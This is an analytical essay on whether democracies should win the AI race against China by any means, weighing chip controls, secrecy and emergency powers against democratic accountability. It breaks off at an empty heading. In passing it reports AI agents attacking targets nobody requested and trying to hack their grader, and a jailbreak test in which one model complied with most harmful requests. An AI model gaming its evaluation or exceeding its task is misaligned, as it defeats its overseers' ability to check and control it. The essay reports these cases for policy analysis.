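# Must democracies win the AI race by any means? The argument and its conflict with democratic government

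## The argument and the conflict inside it

The AI race is the competition, mainly between the United States and China, to build and use the most capable artificial intelligence first. Many governments, companies and writers in democratic countries hold that democracies must win it, because an authoritarian government with the best AI would endanger freedom far beyond its borders. Some of the measures proposed for this reason can weaken democratic government at home. The dispute is over how much self-government a country may give up in order to protect it.

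Frontier AI means the most capable models at a given time, and the companies that build them. A lead is how far one country's best AI is ahead of another's, usually measured in months. Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run models. The word "race" is disputed. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the American company behind the Claude models, objects that a race has a finish line and this contest has none, though it also calls AI leadership "in large part a race for compute". China may also be pursuing a different goal. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* says Chinese developers are racing along "other axes of progress".

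### The premises

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Advanced AI will give great power to whoever leads in it.
2. An authoritarian lead would be much worse than a democratic one.
3. Democracies will keep the lead only if they take certain steps.
4. So democracies should take those steps.

Anthropic's paper contains all four. On the first, the company expects new AI capabilities in targeting or drone swarms to reach the battlefield within weeks. It also expects the best models to speed up research on chips, biotechnology and materials, so a lead in AI would bring a lead in many other fields. On the second, Anthropic argues that authoritarian rule has always depended on human enforcers to watch and punish people, and that powerful AI may end that dependence. It gives the example of Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric data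 and surveillance of communications. Anthropic proposes tighter export controls on chips, action against distillation (training a model on the answers of a more capable one) and faster adoption of AI in democracies. The paper's two scenarios for 2028 differ in whether Washington acts. Anthropic competes with the Chinese laboratories it wants to hold back, which is a reason to check its premises but doesn't make them false.

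The reasoning predates the paper. *Reimagining Democracy's Defense* (Siddarth, 2023) reviewed *Four Battlegrounds*, in which the defence analyst Paul Scharre warned that democracies must lead in AI together or risk a "creeping tide of techno-authoritarianism" around the world.

People can contest each premise separately. Just Security's *Is AI the Right Sword for Democracy?* objected to the first, arguing that there was little proof of AI winning wars and that an enemy might beat it cheaply with radio jamming or inventive camouflage, or by destroying the networks it needs. The essay also judged language models too unreliable for major battlefield decisions, but the models of the time were much weaker than those of 2026. The evidence for the premise has since grown stronger, at least in hacking. For UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*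 (2026), the British and American government institutes that test AI had models attack a simulated company network that nobody was defending. The attack had 32 steps, roughly 20 hours of work for a human expert, and the best US models completed 28.5 of them on average. This result makes it plausible that leading AI confers real power in one field, but it falls far short of showing a decisive military advantage, meaning superiority so great that even nuclear-armed rivals could not resist.

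The "only if" in the third premise means both that the steps work and that nothing milder would. Someone can fear a Chinese lead as much as Anthropic does and still reject a particular step, because it adds nothing to the democracies' lead or because a milder step would add as much.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow from them alone. Under premise 2, a democratic lead is better than an authoritarian one, but this is a reason to want the lead only if the country is still a democracy when it leads. The argument therefore also needs a premise that its supporters rarely state, that the steps taken to win preserve enough of the democracy for its lead to justify them.

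### Should, must, and by any means

The conclusion has three versions, which differ in strength. The mildest is that democracies should lead in AI. In this version a lead is one good thing among others, and it justifies the measures governments take for any industry they value, such as research grants, subsidies for chip plants and visas for engineers. This version is enough to support Scharre's call for immigration reform.

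The middle version is that democracies must lead, and that the lead comes before most other aims, including open trade and chip makers' profits, but doesn't have to come before the constitution. A person who holds this view can support hard restrictions that a legislature has passed and courts can review, and can refuse any step that would abolish the legislature or the courts. Anthropic seems to mean "must" in this sense. It wants elected governments to be responsible for the rules on AI, and it supports safety talks with Chinese experts.

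The strongest version of the argument is that democracies must lead by any means, so nothing matters more than the lead, not even the checks on the government pursuing it. Few people say this outright, but it is often implied. Just Security describes military AI start-ups telling lawmakers that if AI is the arsenal of democracy, then a vote against AI is a vote for authoritarianism, and that anything that slows the technology down is a win for Russia and China. Taken literally, "anything" includes committee hearings, safety audits and lawsuits, since they all take time.

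The measures each version of the argument permits matter more than the writer's choice of verb. It also matters whether the person making the argument can name a measure that goes too far. Someone who says democracies "must" win but can't name one hasn't ruled out winning "by any means."

### What the steps can cost

Democracy here means a system in which voters choose their government in elections it can lose, with independent courts, a free press and power divided among bodies that check one another. It relies on accountability, which is the ability of voters, legislatures, courts and the press to learn what power-holders do and to stop or remove them. A parliament's power to dismiss a minister does little to check that minister if parliament never finds out what the minister did, and a free press is not much of a check if no one can act on what it reports.

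Four means of keeping a lead bear on accountability.

Secrecy damages a democracy's ability to learn because it keeps information about AI systems, their dangers or their use by the state from the public and sometimes from the legislature. When Just Security's essay appeared, the Pentagon would not say which algorithms, if any, it used in its operations, and the head of the software company Palantir had suggested, without sharing any figures, that software was giving Ukraine an edge over Russia. This is a problem for the argument itself, because voters cannot judge whether AI confers great power if the evidence is secret.

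An export control is a law that forbids sending listed goods, software or knowledge abroad without a government licence. It may be the most compatible of the four means with democratic government, since a legislature can write the rules in public. Its drawback is the discretion it gives the officials who grant licences, which becomes a bigger problem when the rules cover knowledge as well as goods.

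An emergency power lets an executive act faster, or with fewer checks, than ordinary law allows. This makes the government's actions harder to stop, at least until a court or legislature intervenes.

The last is concentration, a country's dependence on a few firms for its most important technology. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading frontier firms in the United States and a changing group of dozens in China. Voters cannot remove a company's directors, and a government that relies on three suppliers will find it hard to discipline any of them. Siddarth complained, among other things, that Scharre's book had no answer to this problem.

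Exceptional means are measures to gain or keep a lead that suspend or bypass ordinary accountability. Even a severe chip control is ordinary law if a legislature debated it and a court can strike it down, but the same control imposed by secret order is exceptional.

Under premise 2, a democratic lead is valuable because democracies have elections, courts, a free press and divided power, but some of the steps in premise 3 weaken these. Scharre's own case depends on them, because Scharre thinks democratic processes give American and European decisions about AI a legitimacy that China's decisions lack. Siddarth answered that even in democracies the public has few ways to weigh the risks and rewards of AI. If Siddarth is right, those decisions have less legitimacy than the argument requires, even without any exceptional measures.

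Just Security goes further and holds that illiberalism is never a good defence against illiberalism. It also concedes that democracy is slow by design and that this probably does put the West behind in an AI race. Anyone who wants to keep democracy's checks should be willing to accept that they slow it down.

Defenders of strong measures reply that democracies have long kept military secrets and stayed democracies, and that a rule against any loss of accountability would forbid every classified weapons programme. They add that a country loses only a little freedom by classifying some research, but might lose all of it by falling behind. This seems right as far as it goes, and the dispute is then over how much accountability a given gain in the lead is worth. The answer depends partly on how far ahead the democracies already are.

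### The gap in late 2026

In late 2026 the United States was still ahead of China, and estimates made during the year put its lead at two to about eight months. In October, researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek put their lag at roughly three to six months and thought it could reach nine if they lost all access to distillation, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University put the gap at two to three months in the state newspaper China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). CAISI, the American testing institute, had found that DeepSeek's V4 model, released in preview in April, was about eight months behind. The research group Epoch AI, using data through the end of 2025, calculated that the lag had averaged seven months since 2023 and had never been less than four.

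Estimates of the gap differ partly because of method. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that models appear in jumps, so an analyst has to measure from the nearest frontier model above the laggard, from the nearest one below, or between fitted curves. Percentage scores are a worse measure of the gap. Stanford's AI Index gave the US a lead of 2.7% in March (Business Today, 2026), while Bloomberg Intelligence figures in China Daily put it at 9% in May and 3% in October. Rankings also change quickly. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world on one index in July and ninth by mid-September, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

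The gap also depends on what one compares. In the simulated network attack, Kimi K3 reached only step 17 on average. The gap in compute is much larger than the gap in models. By Epoch AI's figures, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in one year as the Chinese developers Minimax and Zhipu AI combined. The American lead may now grow, because a US rule in force since 19 November restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in data centres abroad. Sources told Reuters that Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to stretch from six months to a year or more if it loses that access entirely (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026). But the current gap may be the wrong measure for deciding whether democracies have time to be careful. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the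 wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) note that part of China's capability derives from American models and chips, and ask what the gap would be if the United States slowed down.

### A yardstick

The following yardstick is an illustration made for this text, and its numbers are invented. Let w be the chance that a democracy leads, s the chance that it stays accountable if it does, and r the chance that freedom survives a rival's lead. The overall chance that freedom survives is then

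ws + (1 − w)r.

Suppose a measure raises w by a and lowers s by b. The chance becomes

(w + a)(s − b) + (1 − w − a)r.

Subtracting the first expression from the second leaves a(s − r) − b(w + a), so the measure pays only if

b < a(s − r) / (w + a).

Take a = 0.1, s = 0.9 and r = 0.2. If the democracy is already likely to lead, with w = 0.7, the limit on b is 0.07/0.8, or 0.0875. If it is likely to lose, with w = 0.3, the limit is 0.07/0.4, or 0.175. A country already ahead should therefore sacrifice less for the same gain than a country behind, because it will probably lead anyway and then have to live with the damage. A lead of a few months does not guarantee w = 0.7, but it puts the United States closer to the first case than to the second.

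In the formula, premises 1 and 2 together amount to the claim that s − r is large, and premise 3 is the claim that a is well above zero. If AI confers less power than people expect, or if free countries could resist a Chinese lead, r rises and the limit drops. With r = 0.6 and w = 0.7, the limit is only 0.0375.

Measures also add up. Suppose the country with w = 0.7 adopts one with b = 0.08, just inside its limit. This changes w to 0.8 and s to 0.82. The limit for the next measure of the same size falls to about 0.069, so a second identical measure would do more harm than good, even though each looks acceptable when officials consider it alone.

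"By any means" fails this test whatever values the variables take. A measure that completely destroyed accountability would have b equal to s, and the right-hand side of the inequality can never exceed s. A supporter of that version has to appeal to something the formula leaves out.

The formula counts the damage to accountability only when the democracy leads. If the damage also makes freedom less likely to survive a rival's lead, lowering r by the same b, the limit becomes a(s − r). That is 0.07 for both countries, so the country behind no longer gets a higher limit. The formula also treats accountability as all or nothing, and doesn't distinguish a power that lapses after a year from a permanent one. Finally, it leaves out the rival's response. A rival that sees the measure may speed up and cancel the gain.

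The formula also omits war and the loss of human control over AI systems, which could end in catastrophe whichever country leads. Including these risks could raise or lower the limit. A measure that speeds up development may make both more likely, in which case the formula makes the measure look better than it is. Anthropic expects a secure lead to have the opposite effect, arguing that companies in a neck-and-neck race feel more pressure to release models without prudent safety measures.

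## The case that democracies must lead, within limits

Some of the people who most want democracies to lead in AI also want firm limits on what a democratic government may do with it. They mean "must" in the middle sense, in which a government has to respect its constitution even at the risk of losing the lead. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, developed this position in five essays between 2024 and November 2026.

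Amodei has a large financial interest in the argument. His company, Anthropic, competes with Chinese laboratories and supplies AI to American defence and intelligence agencies. It filed a draft for a stock market listing in early June 2026, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, writes that by September Anthropic was winning the commercial race and telling investors about a $30 trillion market. But some of Amodei's proposals, such as compulsory testing and limits on military customers, would probably cost Anthropic money.

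### What a lead is for

Dictators depend on human enforcers, who can refuse orders. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei describes AI tools that could replace them. Models could read all the world's electronic communications and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so outright. Personalised AI agents could spend years influencing a citizen's opinions, and armed drones could follow people. A government that no longer needed human cooperation would be very hard to overthrow, because its people would have no powerful AI of their own.

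The threat of repression is a good reason to fear AI in the hands of a dictatorship, but a weaker reason to want democracies to lead. A dictatorship can repress its own people with adequate models, even if they aren't the best. Amodei accepts that several AI powers could hold one another in check while each represses its own people, as in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. A one-year lead might only delay dictatorships from getting these tools by a year, unless democracies used that year to contain the governments that want them.

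Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, doubts that Chinese AI would spread repression abroad. In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, he compares the fear to the old hope that the internet would make countries democratic. The internet did not liberate China, Russia or Iran, and Ding sees no better reason to think that Chinese technology will turn free countries authoritarian. His comparison does not address Anthropic's narrower claim that Chinese exports have helped existing autocrats stifle dissent.

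The military argument starts from what Amodei calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works at 10 to 100 times human speed. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he imagines a state with 100 million of these geniuses assigning ten million to strategy, ten million to making drones, ten million to weapons research, and so on. A rival three years behind might be like medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War. Nuclear weapons might not protect the rival, because AI could find ways to locate submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons or hack the satellites that detect a launch. Amodei isn't sure any of this is feasible, but thinks the stakes are too high to assume it isn't. He also fears a runaway advantage, in which the leader uses each generation of AI to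 build the next and becomes difficult to catch.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds this argument "more asserted than demonstrated". A country can lead in cyber defence, robotics, manufacturing or adoption without leading in the others. A gap matters if it changes what one side can do to the other, for example if China could attack American infrastructure in ways American systems could neither detect nor repair. Even then, the gap might be too small to defeat countermeasures, or might not outlast the next model release. Drones also need minerals, factories and trained units, however good their software is.

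Ding also argues that the history of earlier general-purpose technologies conflicts with Anthropic's claim that new capabilities could reach the battlefield within weeks. Electricity took decades to transform armed forces, mainly through communications, transport and logistics rather than eye-catching weapons. China has also been slow to adopt some technologies that its companies build well. Its businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate, according to ChinAI, so matching American models would not necessarily make China as powerful as the United States.

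I find this history more convincing about drones than about hacking.

A model that finds software flaws is useful almost as soon as it is ready, whereas a drone fleet needs factories and trained crews. Anthropic reports that Firefox's developers, using its Claude Mythos Preview model, fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Ding replies that AI may help defenders as much as attackers, and the Firefox example supports this. Ding's joke that transformative AI is "always two years away" is less convincing now. In September, Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors.

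### Mistakes, time and leverage

Condoleezza Rice, the former US secretary of state, has argued that open societies are better at finding and correcting their errors. This is another argument for a democratic lead in AI, because nobody knows in advance how powerful AI will go wrong, and the country that builds it first needs to be able to find out. In an open society, an engineer can go to a newspaper, a researcher can publish an awkward result, and voters can remove a government that ignored both. Although any of these checks can fail, a one-party state has the power to block all of them.

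Some evidence supports this case. Anthropic says that only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. It also cites a CAISI test that used a well-known trick for getting round a model's safeguards. A DeepSeek model then went along with 94% of plainly harmful requests, while American models did so for only 8%. But these figures compare companies, not political systems, and the Chinese companies have far less money and compute.

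The American record is mixed. In 2026, in what Amodei calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, a swarm of AI agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system grading their performance. The outside evaluator METR investigated, and Amodei publicly cited the incident as a reason to slow down, which looks like error correction. But *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) rejects Amodei's claim that American companies are "carefully preventing" such failures. OpenAI had just admitted to six more cases of worrying behaviour, and its new rules for disclosing future cases contained convenient exceptions.

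One argument for a democratic lead is that outsiders can correct a democratic government's errors. Of all the arguments for such a lead, this is the hardest to reconcile with exceptional means, because outsiders can correct only the errors they know about. A government that wins by hiding its AI work therefore gives up much of the advantage that made its victory desirable.

A comfortable lead would also give democracies time to build AI more carefully. In the January essay Amodei proposes to create this buffer by denying China chips and chip-making equipment for a few years. In a September passage that Shultz quotes, the argument is that American companies could slow down, but only by an amount "limited by the lead" over authoritarian states. If they slowed by more, Chinese projects would pull ahead.

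Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. But the American lead in late 2026, at two to about eight months, is too short to provide that time.

It may stretch further than it seems, though. Suppose the United States leads by L months and delays its own models by x months. If each month of American delay also costs China a fraction f of a month, the lead shrinks by only (1 − f)x, and China draws level when

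x = L / (1 − f).

If L is 6 months and f is one half, a value invented for illustration, the United States could slow by a year before losing its lead. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* points out that if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less capable American models to draw on, which is a reason to think f is above zero. Amodei also wants a crackdown on distillation, which would lengthen the American lead (raising L) but make China less sensitive to an American slowdown (lowering f).

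The American advantage in total computing power also leaves some room to accept limits without losing the lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts that advantage at ten to one and growing.

Finally, Anthropic expects a large lead to give Washington leverage over Beijing on AI safety, trade and security. This is plausible, since a country that is far behind has more to gain from a deal. But the steps taken to get that lead may make a deal harder to negotiate. ChinAI warns that tighter chip controls will undermine cooperation, especially if monitoring built into chips becomes a useful way to verify agreements. Bauschard adds that China might see an overwhelming American lead as a reason to act before it loses the chance.

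### From speeding up to slowing down

Amodei's view of what democracies should do has changed considerably in two years. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he proposed an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would secure the AI supply chain, scale up quickly and keep chips and chip-making equipment from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority, and would share AI's benefits with countries that supported its strategy to promote democracy. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would do better to stop competing and accept the same offer. If all went well, the result might be an "eternal 1991", with democracies durably ahead.

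Amodei did not think AI would favour democracy by itself, and warned that it would probably improve propaganda and surveillance. But the essay's discussion of democracies' own governments is mostly hopeful. He wrote that AI might make courts more impartial and help people claim the public services they are entitled to.

Amodei is much more worried about abuse at home in the January 2026 essay. He ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the greatest danger, but puts democracies with competitive AI second, ahead of AI companies and other autocracies with large data centres. His reason is that democracies have relied on soldiers and officials who might refuse an unlawful order, while AI tools need very few people to operate them, which is also why they are so useful to a dictator. So he would use AI for national defence in all ways "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries".

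In June, Amodei turned these principles into proposals. He called for a regulator modelled on the US aviation authority, with the power to block models that fail tests for cyber, biological or loss-of-control risks, or for automated research that could accelerate the other three. He also proposed making the entente a coalition that would share chips, coordinate safety rules and provide for mutual defence. Its members would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt civil-liberties safeguards.

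The September essay called for slowing the improvement of AI capabilities in three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators access like its own employees have, which Anthropic committed to immediately. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with governments' help where the law prevents such agreements. Third, there would be coordination with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone could verify compliance. In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law that would add speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own development. He still rejected a complete pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

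Amodei has kept that premise in every revision of his argument. But in 2024 he wanted the coalition to scale quickly to get ahead, and by late 2026 he wanted to use part of the lead for work on safety. Under the later version, the value of a longer lead depends on whether companies and governments actually slow down when they have one, and commercial competition gives each company a reason not to.

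### Two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's May 2026 paper describes what the company hopes a longer lead would achieve. In its good scenario, the United States and its allies have closed the loopholes in chip controls and curbed distillation. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, so China doesn't match the advances of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. Democracies use the time to set rules for AI and repair weaknesses in their computer systems. Their lead attracts allies and talent, which extend it further.

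In the bad scenario, Chinese models are only a few months behind. China adopts them faster than the United States does in its economy and armed forces, and its hackers get further into critical infrastructure around the world. Huawei and Alibaba sell cheap, adequate AI to much of the Global South. China gains the advantage without ever having the best model because, in Anthropic's view, countries also compete on adoption, worldwide distribution and political stability, as well as on the models' intelligence.

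The gap in late 2026 is also roughly a few months. The bad scenario is therefore the present gap persisting until AI can do more, and the target of 12 to 24 months would be a large increase. A lead that long would match the year or two that Amodei wants for safety work, but only if democracies spent nearly all of it on that work.

Ding calls the choice between these two futures a false dichotomy and sees it as part of a wider dogmatism, in which Anthropic asserts its assumptions without engaging with contrary evidence. One such assumption is that the world will divide into American and Chinese AI systems. But the American company Perplexity already offers its subscribers a Chinese model, Kimi K2.5. Ding also compares the paper's claim that the window for action is short to preachers' warnings that the end times are near.

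The charge of dogmatism is partly fair. The paper calls its estimates of the gap uncertain and discusses the worry that chip controls will push China to innovate. But it leaves out a scenario that Amodei himself treats as a serious danger, in which the United States leads by two years and its government turns the technology on its own citizens. The paper's scenarios vary the chance that a democracy leads (w in the earlier formula) but take for granted the chance that it stays accountable (s).

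### Who belongs to the coalition

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made a shorter case in the Washington Post in July 2024. He described a choice between a future in which the United States and its allies lead in AI and spread its benefits, and one in which authoritarian governments use AI to entrench their power. He asked for stronger security at AI companies, much more investment in data centres and energy, a clear policy on exports and foreign investment, and new institutions to set global norms. OpenAI needs data centres and electricity, so it too would benefit from the investment he proposed.

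Altman wrote much less than Amodei about what a democratic government must not do at home, which makes his argument easier to extend into one for exceptional means. He was more open to a broad international body and mentioned the International Atomic Energy Agency as one possible model.

Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, thinks Amodei's plan lacks this. Amodei compares AI to nuclear weapons, but the nuclear age also produced a non-proliferation treaty and inspections that covered rivals as well as friends. An engineered disease would not stop at the coalition's borders, so inspectors need access wherever the risks are, including in countries the coalition distrusts. Governments are also more likely to obey rules they helped to write. Ryan notes that Amodei's June essay mentions developing countries, which have weaker health systems and cyber defences, only as recipients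 of benefits.

Ryan also raises the best reply, that such inspection may not work. Talks on verifying the Biological Weapons Convention collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft after a decade of work. Ryan takes this as a reason to start designing verification early and proposes a United Nations process on it before the next big advance in AI.

Amodei's September plan partly answers this criticism, since its third step is coordination with authoritarian governments. But the coalition is supposed to both deny chips to adversaries and reduce dangers that cross borders, and these jobs are hard to combine. A closed group can do the first, but the second requires the adversaries' cooperation. A closed group therefore makes sense if the greatest danger is military domination by China, but much less sense if it is an accident or a pandemic.

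The question of who belongs in the coalition also applies to the United States. The magazine Current Affairs objects to dividing the world into good democracies and bad autocracies when Anthropic is supplying an American military that, under its current president, has just invaded another country. The difficulty remains even for those who don't share the magazine's view of that president. Amodei says that safeguards are already eroding in some democracies, and a coalition that decides which countries count as democracies will find it awkward to apply the test to its strongest member.

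### The limits, and who would enforce them

Amodei's limits go well beyond a general promise to respect democracy. These are the main ones, drawn from the January, June and September essays.

| Limit | Proposed enforcer | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No mass surveillance of citizens | Congress, by restricting the government's purchase of personal data, and then the courts | Courts cannot rule on a programme that nobody knows about |
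| No mass propaganda against citizens | Amodei names none | The line between propaganda and ordinary persuasion is hard to draw |
| No domestic use of fully autonomous weapons | A legal ban on the military and, ideally, the police | The executive would still command the weapons |
| Autonomous weapons must answer to lawful authority | Judges or a legal panel with an off switch, or the weapons' own training | Judges may be too slow, and training may fail |
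| Checks on AI companies | A regulator, outside evaluators and independent governing bodies | Without a law, evaluators depend on the company's consent |

Amodei would also give anyone facing adverse government action, such as a prosecution, access to AI at least as capable as the government's. This would protect people even when officials act within the law.

Most of these limits need new legislation. American law already forbids much domestic surveillance, but Amodei thinks the government could probably record every conversation held in public without violating the Constitution. Until recently nobody could sort through that many recordings, but now AI can. Amodei also complains that legislatures are far slower than AI, and Shultz says Congress no longer passes laws. The executive could therefore have these tools before anyone has written rules for them.

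Companies could refuse to supply a government that exceeds certain limits, and Anthropic has been in dispute with the Pentagon over such limits. But a supplier can enforce its terms only if it knows what its customer is doing. Shultz reports that in June Amodei could not say whether Claude had played a role in a strike that killed Iranian schoolchildren. Karpf makes the more basic objection that an industry shouldn't police itself. A company's refusal may protect citizens in a particular case, but the company isn't accountable to them.

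Amodei's suggestion that weapons could learn to seek out and obey legitimate oversight has a similar weakness. It would give great power to whoever trains the weapons, and the agents that tried to hack their own grader are a reason not to rely on training alone.

The coalition might enforce the limits if members had to respect them to get chips. Amodei already wants members to adopt safeguards, and the smaller members have some bargaining power because American AI companies rely on Taiwanese chip factories and Dutch chip-making machines. But Taiwan relies on the United States for its defence, so it seems unlikely to withhold chips over an American surveillance programme.

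## The case for exceptional powers

Amodei wants legislatures to settle the limits on AI before governments acquire the tools. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, doubts that ordinary lawmaking can keep up. In his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that some form of government project would be building the most advanced AI by 2027 or 2028, under wartime security. Long before AI, writers asked when a government may suspend its own rules, and several of them devised tests that apply to his proposal.

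### A project under government command

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans, to give its owner a decisive military advantage. In the chapter *the free world must prevail* he compares this advantage to that of the coalition in the 1991 Gulf War, which had weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's, destroyed an army of similar size in a 100-hour ground war and lost 292 people. If AI starts to improve itself quickly, he thinks a lead of months could be enough. Like Amodei, he fears that a dictator who no longer needed human soldiers and police could rule permanently. He has little hope for treaties, because in a close race each side would fear that the other was about to abandon the treaty and race ahead.

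Aschenbrenner concludes that no start-up should be in charge. In *IV. The Project*, the leading laboratories merge more or less voluntarily, Congress appropriates trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a core team of a few hundred researchers moves to a secure site. The arrangement might resemble the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing rather than literal nationalisation. He calls his main claim descriptive, meaning that the government will step in whether or not anyone recommends it, but he also recommends this as "the only sane" option.

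*Lock Down the Labs* describes severe security measures. Data centres would be cut off from outside networks and guarded like military bases. Researchers would work in rooms built for handling state secrets, under constant monitoring and with "substantially reduced freedoms to leave". Aschenbrenner accepts that this would slow research, but he would rather have it run at 90% of full speed and stay American than run faster and be stolen by China.

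He argues for a short chain of command partly for the sake of accountability. Without the project, he thinks, a company's chief executive might control something more powerful than an army, and could even overthrow the government. The United States keeps nuclear weapons in check through one chain of command, constrained by laws, courts and generals who can refuse illegal orders, rather than by giving several companies their own arsenals. He also thinks regulation would be too slow for a year in which the situation changed every week and someone had to decide, on ambiguous evidence, whether to delay the next training run by three months.

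This is a serious objection to leaving everything to the companies, but Amodei's worry that AI removes the people who might refuse an order applies to the project too. Aschenbrenner sees this danger in a dictatorship, yet his project would give the same technology to an American president. He admits that hardly anyone has worked out how the project's checks and balances would operate. In a footnote, he says that Congress did not know about the Manhattan Project, suggests not repeating that, and proposes that the Senate confirm key officials. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) later devoted separate chapters to the chain of command, ownership and funding, though the public version is redacted.

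### What Washington has adopted

The idea soon won official backing in the *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress. All 12 commissioners approved the report. The first of its 32 recommendations was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI at least as good as humans at every kind of thinking. Congress would let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The defence secretary would give AI supplies a "DX rating", which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before any others.

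A programme that Congress debates and funds isn't an exceptional means in itself. But the recommendation doesn't include an end date or specify who would supervise the programme.

Washington has since adopted the comparison with the Manhattan Project more readily than the programme itself. The executive order that launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project" (Federal Register, 2025). The mission aims to make American science more productive with AI, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025). It is not a plan to take over the AI companies. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* describes a related push for the national laboratories, which developed the atomic bomb, to collaborate with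 frontier AI companies. A nonprofit group is doing part of the work on securing the AI labs. SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* reports that over 50 participants, including laboratory decision-makers and national security leaders, are helping the group draw up a technical plan.

*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* checked the essay's forecasts against events up to May 2026. Most of the forecasts about technology and infrastructure had come true or were on track. Most of the political programme had not happened: the laboratories had not merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions, and democracies had not formed a coordinated coalition. The government had loosened export controls, though it tightened some of them again in November. Aschenbrenner's deadline of 2027 or 2028 has not passed, so his central prediction could still come true.

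Self-regulation expanded in September 2026, when President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills the same month (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Even the commission's latest AI proposals, as summarised in Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), are fairly ordinary regulation, such as independent security checks on Chinese models in sensitive uses.

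In October, Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal work on AI. Gulf News' *Trump unveils 'Super Intelligence Force' as US races ahead in AI* describes it as a four-member team under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) notes that the announcement did not specify the force's powers or who would oversee it. The force may turn out to be only a committee, but Congress and the courts cannot easily judge whether it has exceeded its powers if those powers are undefined.

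### Older arguments for breaking the rules

In April 1861, with rebels threatening to cut Washington off from the north, Abraham Lincoln let the army hold people without charge. The chief justice ruled that only Congress could permit this. Lincoln replied in a message to Congress that July, asking whether all the laws but one were "to go unexecuted", and the government to fall to pieces, so that this one law might survive. He added that he didn't think he had broken it, since the Constitution allows such detention in a rebellion and does not specify who decides.

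Lincoln's question is hard to dismiss, because a constitution protects nobody if it forbids the actions needed to save it. But Lincoln faced a rebellion that everyone could see, and he openly defended his actions to Congress, which could have rejected them. Three years later, he stood for re-election during the war. A president who secretly set aside a law to stay ahead in AI could also claim that doing so was necessary, but could not claim to have answered to Congress and voters as Lincoln did.

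Karl Loewenstein, a German jurist who had left for the United States after the Nazis took power, gave a different reason in *Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights* (1937). Fascist parties had used free speech, free assembly and elections to destroy the system that granted them. Loewenstein wanted democracies to fight back, for example by banning private militias and political uniforms, even if that meant compromising some of their own principles. Aschenbrenner's case for locking down the laboratories is similar, because he thinks China benefits from their openness. But his restrictions would fall mostly on scientists who have done nothing against democracy, whereas Loewenstein's applied to movements that wanted to abolish it.

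In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), the American law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue that judges and legislators should defer to the executive until an emergency has passed. In their view, governments always trade some liberty for security, and emergencies change the best trade. The executive can act quickly and has secret information about the threat. Judges and legislators are slower and know less, so their interference is more likely to do harm. Posner and Vermeule accept that the executive can be wrong, but argue that it has no particular tendency to do worse in emergencies than in normal times, and that courts can't reliably improve on its decisions.

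Their argument fits a sudden attack better than the AI race. The executive may well know more than Congress about Chinese spying, but AI companies know most about what their models can do, and outside evaluators may know more about the dangers than the White House does. Speed also matters less in a race that lasts for years, because courts have time to rule.

### How grave and how near

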